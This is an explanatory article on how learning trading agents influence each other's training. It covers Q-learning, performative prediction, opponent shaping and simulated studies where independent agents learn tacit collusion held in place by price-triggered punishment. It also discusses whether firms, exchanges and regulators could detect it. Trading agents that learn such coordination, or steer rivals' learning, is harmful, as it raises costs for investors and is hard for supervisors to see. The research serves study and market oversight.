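# Feedback loops among learning trading agents, and whether human supervisors can detect them

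## Trading agents, how they learn, and who oversees them

A trading agent is a computer program that decides when to buy or sell a financial asset, how much and at what price, and then sends the orders itself. Such programs have been common in financial markets for years. Many of them follow rules that people wrote, but a learning agent changes its own strategy in response to the results of its trades. When several learning agents share a market, each agent's trades affect the others' results by moving prices and taking up offers that the others might have taken. This creates a feedback loop in which one agent's trades alter what the others learn, and their changed trades alter what the first one learns.

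Economists and regulators worry that such a loop could settle into a pattern where the agents compete less and their customers pay more, even though nobody programmed this and the firms never communicated. They also worry that it could make price swings larger. Whether supervisors would notice either effect depends on how orders determine prices and how the agents change their strategies in response to results.

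### Orders, spreads and price impact

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |

The spread is the gap between the best selling price and the best buying price, here 2 cents. A customer who wants 100 shares at once pays $10.02 a share, and one who sells 100 at once receives $10.00 a share. If one trader posted both offers, that trader has bought and sold 100 shares and kept $2. This is called market making, and a trader who does it is a market maker or dealer. Market making was among the first parts of finance that programs took over. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*,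 dates the change to the late 2000s, when high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within tiny fractions of a second, became the market makers on most venues.

If a customer now buys 500 shares, the order takes all 200 offered at $10.02 and all 300 at $10.03, for an average price of $10.026. The lowest remaining offer is $10.05, so the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer rises from $10.01 to $10.025. This 1.5-cent rise is the order's price impact. Some of it may fade as market makers post new offers, but some may last because they have to allow for the chance that the buyer had good information.

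That chance is also one reason the spread exists. A market maker who sells at $10.02 to somebody with early news that the share is worth $10.10 loses 8 cents a share. Aldridge takes the standard account of this from two 1985 models. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a dealer sets the spread wide enough to make up for losses to better-informed customers. In Kyle's, an informed trader hides among "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders without knowing who sent which. Much of the research on learning agents starts from these two models and replaces the dealer or the informed trader with learning programs.

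### Fixed rules and learned strategies

A fixed-rule algorithm may be elaborate. It might quote 1 cent either side of the midpoint, widen to 3 cents after a sharp price move, and stop buying once it holds 10,000 shares. It reacts to the market, but the same conditions will produce the same orders next year unless a programmer edits the rule. With a learning agent, the programmer supplies a goal, a list of permitted actions and a procedure for updating, and the agent develops the rule by trading. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Wharton School economist Goldstein says the novelty is that these programs arrive at strategies that the people who deployed them would not have envisioned.

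The usual procedure is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In trading, the reward is usually profit, or cost with a minus sign. The simplest widely used version is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of a situation and an action, and after every step it revises one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

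Here s is the state, which is what the agent observes before acting, such as the last price. The action a might be a quote or an order size. Q(s,a) is the agent's current estimate of what that action is worth in that state, counting both immediate and later profits. The reward r is what the agent has just earned, and s′ is the state that follows. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the table for that new state across all available actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts relative to immediate profit. If γ is 0, only immediate profit counts. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one new result shifts the old estimate.

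Suppose a market-making agent's table gives a value of 10 to quoting a 3-cent spread in the current state. The agent quotes 3 cents and earns 4, and the best entry for the next state is 12. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the bracketed term is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, and the new entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14.8 = 10.48. The action did better than the table implied, so the agent is now slightly more likely to repeat it. The formula has no term for other traders, who affect the agent only through the reward r and the next state s′.

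Q-learning agents explore, because an agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out about the others. Under one common rule, an agent picks an action at random with some small probability, say one time in twenty, and otherwise takes the best one it has found. Goldstein notes that agents generally explore less over time, as their estimates become more reliable. The table is practical only for small problems. Where the state includes dozens of market measurements, designers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the values, and the update works in much the same way.

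### Learning while trading, and retraining on stored data

An agent that learns while trading applies an update of this sort after each result, so its strategy at noon may differ from its strategy at ten. With periodic retraining, the strategy stays fixed while the market is open. Engineers collect the data, train a new version offline, compare it with the old one and decide whether to release it. Retraining slows the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because the stored data still contain the other agents' reactions. Testing the new version offline is also difficult, because a plain replay repeats the orders others placed while the old version was trading, whatever the new version does.

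Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, has published an unusually full account of a retrained system. The system sets the waiting period for the Midpoint Extended Life Order, an order type for patient investors. These orders trade at the midpoint of the best buy and sell prices, and only after a wait that protects them from traders who are about to profit from a price change. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to 10 milliseconds in 2020. It then asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let a reinforcement-learning system set the wait, and the SEC agreed in September 2023. The approval order, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), reproduces Nasdaq's description word for word.

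Nasdaq's engineers built a simulation of the order type's book from data for the first quarter of 2022. The 380 shares it covered, out of 6,257, accounted for about 67% of the volume. Every 30 seconds, the model used 142 categories of data to choose one of five actions for each share: leave the wait alone, or lengthen or shorten it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The engineers rewarded it for getting more orders filled and for lower "mark-outs", a measure of how the price moves after a trade. In normal conditions the wait stays between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, and a separate safeguard raises it to 12 milliseconds when prices become unstable.

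During the trading day, the system changes the wait every 30 seconds, using an already trained strategy to respond to conditions. It is retrained weekly, outside market hours, and Nasdaq releases the new version only if it judges that it will do better. In its own simulation, Nasdaq reported 20.3% more fills and 11.4% lower mark-outs than under the fixed 10-millisecond wait. These figures reflect what the exchange expected before launch and don't measure what happened once real traders adapted to the new timer.

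### Competitive and cartel benchmarks

To judge whether agents have learned to compete less, a researcher needs to know how they would trade under full competition. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price, and that every hundred shares either of them buys raises the price both pay by 1 cent. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by 8 cents and each earns 4 cents a share, or $16. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and it serves as the competitive benchmark. With only two traders, the competitive profit is well above zero, so a substantial profit is not by itself evidence of collusion.

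If each buys only 300 shares, the price rises by 6 cents and each earns $18. No other pair of orders earns the two of them more in total, so this is the cartel benchmark. But a trader who expects the other to buy 300 does best by buying 450, which earns $20.25 and leaves the other with $13.50. For the cartel outcome to last, something has to stop both traders from doing this, and much of the research on learning agents is about what that might be.

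An index places any observed result between the two benchmarks:

(observed − competitive) / (cartel − competitive)

If the observed profit is 17, the competitive profit is 10 and the cartel profit is 20, the index is (17 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.7. The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the cartel outcome. A negative value means the agents did worse than under competition, for instance because they traded too aggressively. The same formula works for agents that try to keep trading costs down. If their costs are 13, compared with 20 under competition and 10 under a cartel, the index is also 0.7.

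The index measures profit, which may not change in proportion to behaviour. In the example of the two traders, orders of 350 shares each lie exactly halfway between competition and cartel, yet the traders earn $17.50 each and score 0.75. Small errors also matter more when the benchmarks are close together. If they are only $2 apart, a 50-cent error in measured profit changes the score by 0.25. The index also does not identify causes. Profits above the competitive benchmark, or costs below it, are a supra-competitive outcome whatever their cause. Tacit collusion is a narrower idea, in which the agents' responses to each other sustain that outcome without agreement or communication.

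Both benchmarks also depend on quantities such as the asset's true value and the amount of noise trading, which the researcher chooses in a simulation but somebody has to estimate on a real exchange.

### What firms have put into use

Nasdaq's timer shows that a major exchange was willing to let reinforcement learning control a live market setting, and that a regulator was willing to allow it. But it is weak evidence about learning traders, because the system never chooses to buy or sell anything. Execution programs, which split a client's large order into many small ones to limit its price impact, are closer to learning traders. RBC Capital Markets, the investment-banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada, launched one called Aiden in 2020 and describes it as using deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. RBC's own description establishes that the method is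 on sale, but not how much Aiden keeps learning in use or how often it encounters other learning programs in the market.

The broadest figures on adoption come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, and published in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the results. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI in some form, compared with 75% in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two figures are only roughly comparable because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported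 agents with broad autonomy.

The agents behind that 80% include software for jobs such as coding assistance and customer communications, so the figure doesn't measure the use of trading agents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's reading of the results, reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. Hong Kong's securities regulator found a similar pattern when it surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% already used agentic AI, chiefly for retrieving data, drafting, software development and office workflows, with some trading-related work.

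Industry accounts are just as cautious. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders cite the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *Financial Times*, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The report does not define "AI". Automated programs were placing orders without a person approving each one long before the present wave of AI, so a ban on "AI" decisions probably concerns newer systems, such as agents built on language models. It may not cover an execution program whose settings are tuned by reinforcement learning.

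None of these figures measures how many agents learn from their own trading results. Goldstein says no available data show which market participants rely on which algorithms. He adds that theory offers little help, because economists have not established what equilibrium means for large reinforcement-learning programs that adapt to one another, so researchers rely on simulation. Goldstein regards the results as quite credible for real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer in a laboratory, cannot distinguish an experiment from real trading. A bigger objection is that, even if the program is the same, the simulated market has a handful of traders, a few possible actions and as many rounds of practice as the researcher likes, so the results apply to real markets only to the extent that real markets share those features.

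### Who oversees the agents

Three kinds of supervisor could in principle catch a harmful loop. The firm's risk managers and compliance officers are closest to the agent and can examine the program and switch it off. The FCA wants senior managers to be personally responsible for their firms' AI systems. The trading venue runs the order book, sees the orders that reach it and enforces its own rules. Nasdaq, for example, undertook to monitor the use of its midpoint orders in real time. The regulator, such as the SEC or the FCA, makes and enforces rules across many firms and venues, so it has the widest view but is furthest from any single program. The FCA's data sets run to about 1 billion rows a day, according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), and the agency is building AI tools to search them for market abuse.

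## How one agent's trade becomes another agent's training signal

A sale by one trading agent can lower the prices that a rival agent observes, reduce what the rival earns on its own sale, and affect the data that engineers use to train the rival's next version. Each of these is a training signal, meaning an observation or reward that changes what an agent does later. A small simulated market lets us follow one sale through all three channels with exact numbers.

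### A market with two sellers

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, study two agents that must each sell 100 units of the same asset over 10 periods. In every period both agents choose how much to sell at the same moment, and both receive the same price. Their sales lower that price, and part of the fall carries over to the next period:

execution price = last price − a × total sales

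next price = last price − κ × total sales + random shock

The starting price is 10, the price coefficient a is 0.002 (this a is not the action in the Q-learning formula), and κ is 0.001. Koulouris and Campajola set the random shock close to zero, so practically every price change comes from the agents' own sales. An agent's reward for a period is the money it receives minus 100, the value of 10 units at the starting price.

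If both agents sell 10 units in the first period, total sales are 20 and the execution price is 10 − 0.002 × 20 = 9.96. Each agent receives 99.60, for a reward of −0.40, and the next price is 9.98. If the second agent sells 20 units instead, the execution price is 9.94. The first agent receives 99.40 for the same 10 units, its reward is −0.60, and the next price is 9.97.

### Prices and fills

Because of the rival's larger sale, the first agent observes a price of 9.97 instead of 9.98. Koulouris and Campajola do not give either agent the other's trades, holdings or rewards, but in this market an agent could calculate the other's trade from the price change and its own trade. Each unit sold lowers the price by 0.001, so a fall of 0.03 means that the two agents sold 30 units in total. The first agent sold 10, so the rival sold 20.

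An agent can rarely do that calculation with real prices. If the random shock typically moved the price by 0.01, it would be as large as the price difference between a rival selling 10 units and one selling 20, so the agent could learn very little from a single price. Koulouris and Campajola list stronger price noise as something to test in future work.

An agent can also learn from whether its offers are filled. Suppose a market-making agent offers 200 shares at $10.02 and a rival then offers 200 at $10.01. The next customer who wants 200 shares buys from the rival, and the first agent sells nothing. If the first agent learns this way, it will lower its estimate of what an offer at $10.02 is worth, even though the offer would have succeeded without the rival.

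This channel works as fast as market data reach the agent. In the liquidation game the agents trade simultaneously, so the earliest they can react is the second period. Reacting requires no new learning, because even an agent with a fixed strategy responds to a different price. But the agent also uses the observation to identify its current situation, which determines which of its estimates the next result will change.

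The exchange has a timestamped record of the orders behind the fall in price. A firm can also log what its agent observed before each decision. An outsider who sees only public prices usually cannot tell who caused the fall.

### Rewards

Suppose the first agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate α of 0.1 and puts no weight on the future. Its table values selling 10 units in the first period at −0.40. After the rival sells 20, the first agent's reward is −0.60, and the entry becomes 0.9 × (−0.40) + 0.1 × (−0.60) = −0.42. This example uses Koulouris and Campajola's market but is not one of their results, because they train their agents with a different method.

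The one-period calculation shows how the reward enters the table, but it is a poor guide to what the agent would do next, because a sensible seller has to count all ten periods. An agent that ignored the future would sell as much as it could at once, since selling 11 units instead of 10 brings in almost 10 more in that period. If both agents sell 10 units every period, each ends with a total reward of −13.00. If the rival sells 20 units in the first period and spreads its other 80 evenly over the rest, the first agent's total drops to −13.50, while the rival's improves to about −12.67.

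Suppose the agent keeps estimates of the total reward from different opening sales, and moves an estimate one-tenth of the way towards each new result. Its estimate for opening with 10 units was −13.00 and is now −13.05. If its estimate for opening with 12 units is −13.03, then 12 is now the better choice, and the agent opens with 12 in the next round. A rival that goes back to selling 10 units now gets an execution price of 9.956 and a first-period reward of −0.44, where it used to get −0.40, and the next price is 9.978 instead of 9.98. The rival's earlier sale has therefore reduced its own later reward by changing the other agent's estimates.

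How quickly a sale affects a rival's reward depends on the market model. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) uses a version meant for a fairly liquid asset, where the temporary price fall depends only on an agent's own sale. With the same numbers as above, selling 10 units in the first period then gives a reward of −0.20 whatever the rival does. The rival's sale of 20 units affects the agent only from the second period, when the lower starting price reduces its reward from −0.40 to −0.50.

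Evidence for this channel comes from market data as well as simulation. Lillo and Macrì cite a study of many real executions, which found that the cost of selling an asset depends strongly on whether others are selling it too. This finding supports the link from one trader's orders to another's reward, but it doesn't show whether either trader learns from the reward.

An agent may learn from a trade immediately, as in Q-learning, or much later. Koulouris and Campajola use proximal policy optimisation, a method that directly adjusts a neural network's choice of trades and limits how far each update can move it. Both agents keep their strategies fixed for 200 complete sales, giving each 2,000 decisions to learn from. They then update separately and discard the data. A training run of 40,000 sales therefore includes 200 updates.

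A change from −13.00 to −13.05 happens inside the agent, so the exchange cannot see it, though it may later see a different order as a result. The firm can reconstruct the change if it keeps the rewards and successive versions of the agent. Even then, the reward is a single number that does not identify who caused it.

### Stored data and hidden feedback loops

The slowest channel is the data that engineers store for retraining. If the rival opened with 20 units all week, the next version of the agent will be suited to a rival that opens that way, even if the rival has since changed. The new version's trades then enter the rival's data. With weekly retraining, as in Nasdaq's order timer, one full loop can take two weeks. One firm's stored data and successive agent versions form a fairly complete record of its half of the loop, but the other half is at another firm.

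*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, distinguishes direct from hidden feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world, even if they are otherwise unconnected. The paper gives the hypothetical example of two stock-market prediction models at different investment companies, where an improvement or a bug in one may change how the other bids and buys.

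They also argue that feedback loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when engineers update models infrequently. Slower retraining gives people more time to inspect each version, but it also puts more time and more unrelated market events between a cause and its effect. For direct loops, they suggest adding some randomness to a model's choices or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. A trading firm can randomise its own orders, but it can't collect market data free of its rivals' influence.

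### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a theory of models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. Stock prices are one of its examples, because forecasts drive trades and trades move prices. Its central question is whether a model that is repeatedly retrained eventually stops changing.

Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

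θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*)

In this definition, the data are fixed as those that θ* produces. If engineers deploy a stable model, collect the resulting data and retrain, they get the same model back.

Suppose a piece of news is worth 4 cents a share, and a firm that trades on its own model's forecasts adds another half-cent to the price for every cent of rise the model predicts. If the model first predicts no rise, the price rises by 4 cents. Retrained on that result, the model predicts 4, and the price rises by 6. The next forecasts are 6, 7 and 7.5, and they approach 8, where the forecast equals the actual rise. If the firm's trades instead add 1.5 cents for every cent predicted, the forecasts run 0, 4, 10, 19 and keep growing.

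Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Smooth means that the function's slope changes at a rate of at most β, and strongly convex means that the function curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount m. Retraining then converges if ε < m/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model (0.5 and 1.5 in the example). For the squared error of a simple price forecast, m and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1.

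They also show by example that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds no guarantee in those cases. Neural networks generally don't have strongly convex error functions, so the theorem does not cover agents built on them, and a particular agent may or may not settle.

Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose traders buy today whenever a model puts the chance of a rise tomorrow above one half, and their buying leaves no rise for tomorrow. Otherwise, the price rises tomorrow. A model retrained only on the latest day then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. This is a market version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) returns to that example but retrains the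 model on the whole history. If the first forecast is 0, the next five are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6, and later forecasts approach one half. How much old data a firm keeps can therefore determine whether its forecasts settle.

### Several firms retraining at once

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory to several learners, where each one's data depend on everybody's models. A performatively stable equilibrium is a set of models such that no player would change its own, given the data that the whole set produces. Suppose rivals affect a player only through its data, and let r be a player's εβ/m, with ε now measuring how strongly its data respond to changes in all the players' models. Repeated retraining then converges if

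√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

When r is 0.5 for every firm, three firms give a value of 0.87, which meets the condition. A fourth firm raises the value to exactly 1, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though no firm's r has increased. A supervisor who checked each firm's model separately would find no change. Goldstein similarly argues that analysing each trading algorithm in isolation is not enough, because its environment consists of other algorithms.

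The motivating example in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) is a group of hedge funds that forecast prices they themselves move, with each fund's influence measured by its capital. Each fund adjusts its forecasting model slightly after every round. For a given total influence, the forecasts converge if the funds learn slowly enough. But at any fixed learning rate, the system can become chaotic once total influence passes some limit, and tiny initial differences then grow until nobody can predict its path. New funds can push a market past that limit even if no existing fund changes how it learns. The proof concerns simple linear forecasts, and Piliouras and Yu do not estimate how close a real market might be to the limit.

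More reassuringly, Farina and Perdomo show that if every player uses a "no-regret" algorithm, stability follows regardless of how many players there are or how strongly they affect the data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average error over a long run comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error, has this property when the error function is convex and the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

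However, the stable outcome is a mixture of past models. To use it, one would have to pick a past round at random and bring back every player's model from that round. Trading firms normally run their latest version, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latest versions will settle. The result is therefore compatible with chaos in Piliouras and Yu's model, which also differs in that the funds keep their learning rates fixed. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the data respond more than slightly too strongly, the search falls into a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

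A stable model can also be a bad one. Farina and Perdomo point to known examples where the stable solution has the largest possible error once its own effect on the data is included. If the models in a market were stable, the firms would have no reason to retrain them, but prices could still be inaccurate and customers could still get uncompetitive terms.

### Learning from a rival that also learns

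The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes a fixed environment, where the same action in the same situation always leads to the same rewards and next situations with the same probabilities. It also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

A learning rival breaks the first of these assumptions. The liquidation game always starts with a price of 10, 100 units for the agent to sell and ten periods remaining. Yet selling 10 units at that point earns −0.40 while the rival opens with 10, and −0.60 once the rival has learned to open with 20. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. The agent's old estimates are based on how the rival used to trade, and an average of old and new results may not match the rival's behavior at any time.

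A higher learning rate helps an agent keep up with its rival but also makes it react to random price moves. Its frequent changes also make the rival's environment less steady. After ten rewards of −0.60, an agent with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 has moved its first-period estimate from −0.40 to about −0.53, while one with an α of 0.01 has only reached −0.42.

Agents may still settle without the guarantee. In Koulouris and Campajola's experiments, all ten pairs of agents arrived at similar selling schedules, with costs below the competitive benchmark. The training procedure helped by lowering the learning rate throughout each run and reducing the random variation in trades over the first three-quarters of it. Both would make the agents' behavior change more slowly near the end of the run, whatever the rival was doing, but an agent that keeps learning in a live market has no such end point.

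### Accidental influence and opponent shaping

An agent that opens with 20 units because this earns it more changes its rival's estimates only by accident, since its own update doesn't account for the rival's learning. In opponent shaping, by contrast, a learner chooses its actions partly to influence what another learner will do after that learner's next update.

The idea became prominent with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected reward when the two agents use strategies θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the rival's expected next learning step. That step depends on θ₁ because the first agent's behaviour affects the rewards the rival learns from.

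Shaping goes further than accounting for one's own price impact. Narang and colleagues distinguish a stable equilibrium, where each player ignores its own effect on the data, from a Nash equilibrium, where each player accounts for that effect but treats the others' models as fixed. A shaping agent also accounts for how the others' models will change. In the liquidation game, it might accept losses over several complete sales until the rival had learned to avoid large opening orders, then profit from the rival's slower selling. To plan this, it would need an estimate of how the rival learns and a planning horizon that extends beyond the rival's next update.

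Koulouris and Campajola's agents receive no information about each other's networks, their memory of prices and trades resets before every new sale, and each maximises its reward within a single sale. One agent's responses can still change what the other learns, but the agents are not trained to produce that effect. Goldstein reports simulated agents that learn to push up a price and profit from momentum traders, who buy because the price is rising. Those agents exploit the way momentum traders respond to prices rather than steering another agent's learning. Neither experiment therefore demonstrates opponent shaping in a market.

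Deliberate and accidental influence could produce identical orders, so an investigator might not be able to tell them apart from an exchange's records. The training code could help, because a LOLA-style agent's code has to include a term for the rival's next update. An agent that learned to shape its rivals through long trial and error would not need that term, so the investigator would have to check how long its designers let it collect rewards and how much of the past it could remember.

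## Coordination held in place by punishment

Opponent shaping requires an agent to plan around its rival's learning. Two agents can also learn to trade less aggressively without such planning, provided that each remembers recent prices and trades more aggressively after an unusual one. If one agent abandons this restraint, it causes an unusual price, the other agent responds, and the first agent earns less for a while. Over many repetitions, the first agent lowers its estimate of what it gains by doing so, until restraint looks better. Economists call the response a punishment, although the programs need not represent it as one.

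### When a departure stops paying

Imagine the two share traders from the first section get the same opportunity every round. Each earns $18 per round when both buy 300 shares. If one buys 450 instead, it earns $20.25 that round, but the price rises by 7.5 cents rather than 6, and the other trader can see that before the next round. Suppose both traders respond to such a rise by going back to the competitive order of 400 shares for T rounds, earning $16 each per round, and then return to 300.

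The departure brings an immediate gain, G, of $2.25. Each round of punishment costs the departing trader L = $2 compared with continued restraint. With a discount factor of γ, departing loses money overall if

γL + γ²L + … + γᵀL > G

With γ at 0.9, one round of punishment costs $1.80, which is too little to deter the departure. Two rounds cost $3.42, which is enough. With γ at 0.5, even endless punishment costs only $2, so going back to competitive orders can never deter the departure.

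A Q-learning agent's table can come to reflect this inequality without the agent solving it. While restraint lasts, buying 300 shares after a normal price is worth 18 + 0.9 × 18 + …, or $180. If the other trader never responded, buying 450 once would be worth 20.25 + 0.9 × 180 = $182.25, and the agent would switch to it. With two rounds of punishment, the same order is worth only $178.83. The agent can learn this without any concept of a rival or a threat, by occasionally buying 450 at random and recording what follows.

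The trader who responds also has a reason to do so, because the competitive order of 400 shares is each trader's best reply when the other orders 400. The agents need memory, because one that did not observe the last price could not respond differently to a 7.5-cent rise and a 6-cent rise.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues brought this idea to prominence with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), a study of simulated firms that set prices for goods. The firms' independent Q-learning programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In the central test, as Koulouris and Campajola summarise it, forcing one program to cut its price set off temporary retaliation, after which the programs gradually returned to cooperation. Traders face a harder problem than those firms because they see a market price moved by many people's orders, not what a particular rival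 did.

### A market with informed speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market that includes this difficulty. In each period, the participants trade a new asset that lasts for that period only, much like an option about to expire. Its value v is random, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The market has four kinds of participant:

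- Two informed speculators know v exactly. Each chooses an order x and earns (v − p)x, where p is the price.
- Noise traders place a random order that averages zero. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how noisy the market is.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about v. They buy when the price is below its long-run average of 1 and sell when it is above, in the amount z = −ξ(p − 1). Dou and colleagues have in mind retail investors who trade on chart patterns, or pension funds that hedge a short-term risk.
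- A market maker sees y, the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but cannot tell who sent what. It sets the price and takes on whatever the others leave over.

The market maker chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

The first term is the cost of holding inventory, and the second penalises a price far from the asset's value. In the main experiments ξ is 500 and θ is 0.1, so inventory matters far more and the price is very close to 1 + y/500. The market maker also has to learn its pricing rule, which it does by fitting regressions to the last 10,000 periods.

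Suppose the asset turns out to be worth 2, and leave noise aside. The pricing rule then implies the following outcomes, where "halfway" means that both speculators place orders midway between the two benchmarks:

| | Competitive | Halfway | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each speculator's order | 166.7 | 145.8 | 125.0 |
| Price | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Each speculator's profit | 55.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |

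By trading less, the speculators keep the price further below the asset's value and earn more on each unit. Their cartel profit is one-eighth above the competitive profit, as it was for the two share traders.

The information-insensitive investors keep the market maker from focusing on what orders reveal. If there are few of them, the market maker reads each order for information, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to protect what they know. Prices then reveal little about how any speculator traded. Dou and colleagues prove that fully rational speculators can sustain restraint through price-triggered punishment only if ξ is large enough relative to θ and σ is small enough.

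### How the speculators learn

Each speculator runs its own Q-learning program, which observes the previous period's price and asset value, along with the current value. It needs both earlier figures because a big price move is suspicious only if the asset's value did not justify it. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, each program's Q-table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. The learning rate is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.95. Each program starts by choosing all its orders at random, and this exploration fades so slowly that, on average, it tries each order size about 1.3 million times through random choice alone.

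Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each market setting. They ended an experiment only when the speculators' strategies in every session had stayed unchanged for a million consecutive periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods across the experiments. If a period lasted one second, the shortest experiment would fill more than three years of US stock-market hours and the longest more than 8,000 years.

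In their explanation, both programs begin by trading aggressively because large orders look profitable while the other program is choosing at random. Once both trade this way, profits fall, and over many updates the table entries for large orders fall too. Eventually, a smaller order has the highest entry in situations where the last price move was moderate. Smaller orders lead to another moderate move, which brings the programs back to the same kind of situation and strengthens the habit. After a large price move, however, the large order still has the highest entry, and this remaining habit of trading aggressively works as the punishment.

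### What happened when noise was low

With σ at 0.1, the speculators averaged about 0.75 on the profit index from the first section, earning about 10% more than the competitive profit. The index makes the effect look larger than it is, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more. Each speculator made about 54 per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. They would have lost roughly 98 even to competing speculators, who also know the asset's value, so coordination accounts for about 10 of the loss.

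Dou and colleagues report that markets with more coordination have lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. They show the sizes of these differences only in charts, so the figures here are rough calculations from their formulas for the halfway column of the table, which also has an index of 0.75. Price informativeness, which they measure as the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of the noise order, would be about 23% below its competitive level. The gap between price and value would be 25% wider. Liquidity, which they measure by how little an extra noise order changes the market maker's inventory, would be about 30% lower, though with these settings the market maker ends up holding almost none of the extra order in either case.

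High profits alone don't show why the programs hold back, so Dou and colleagues disturbed the market after learning had finished. In one experiment, they added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the programs. When this order was 0.25% of a program's average order, the programs did not react on average. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, the programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount at each size. The response was much weaker one period later.

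Economic theory predicts this pattern when traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold. But some of it may come from rounding. With these settings, the smallest disturbance moves the price by about 0.0006, usually less than the gap between neighbouring price levels in the table, so the programs would rarely have registered it. The experiment also shows that the programs punish even when neither speculator has departed from the usual pattern, if the price looks as if one had.

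In another experiment, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more than usual in that period, and the other earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, because both programs were reacting to the same price, and both earned less than usual. Numerical tests suggested that neither program could gain from a small change to its strategy, although the pair did not meet the strictest definition of an equilibrium with credible threats.

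The strongest evidence comes from removing the speculators' memory of the last price. Without it, they failed to learn the punishment pattern, and the index fell to zero. Longer histories raised their profits. Profits also rose with the discount factor, as the inequality for the two share traders would suggest, and the index fell as the number of speculators grew beyond about four.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) described a paradox. When prices reveal a lot about the speculators' orders, departures from coordination are easier to detect, which supports coordination. But coordination makes the speculators trade less on what they know, so prices reveal less about the asset.

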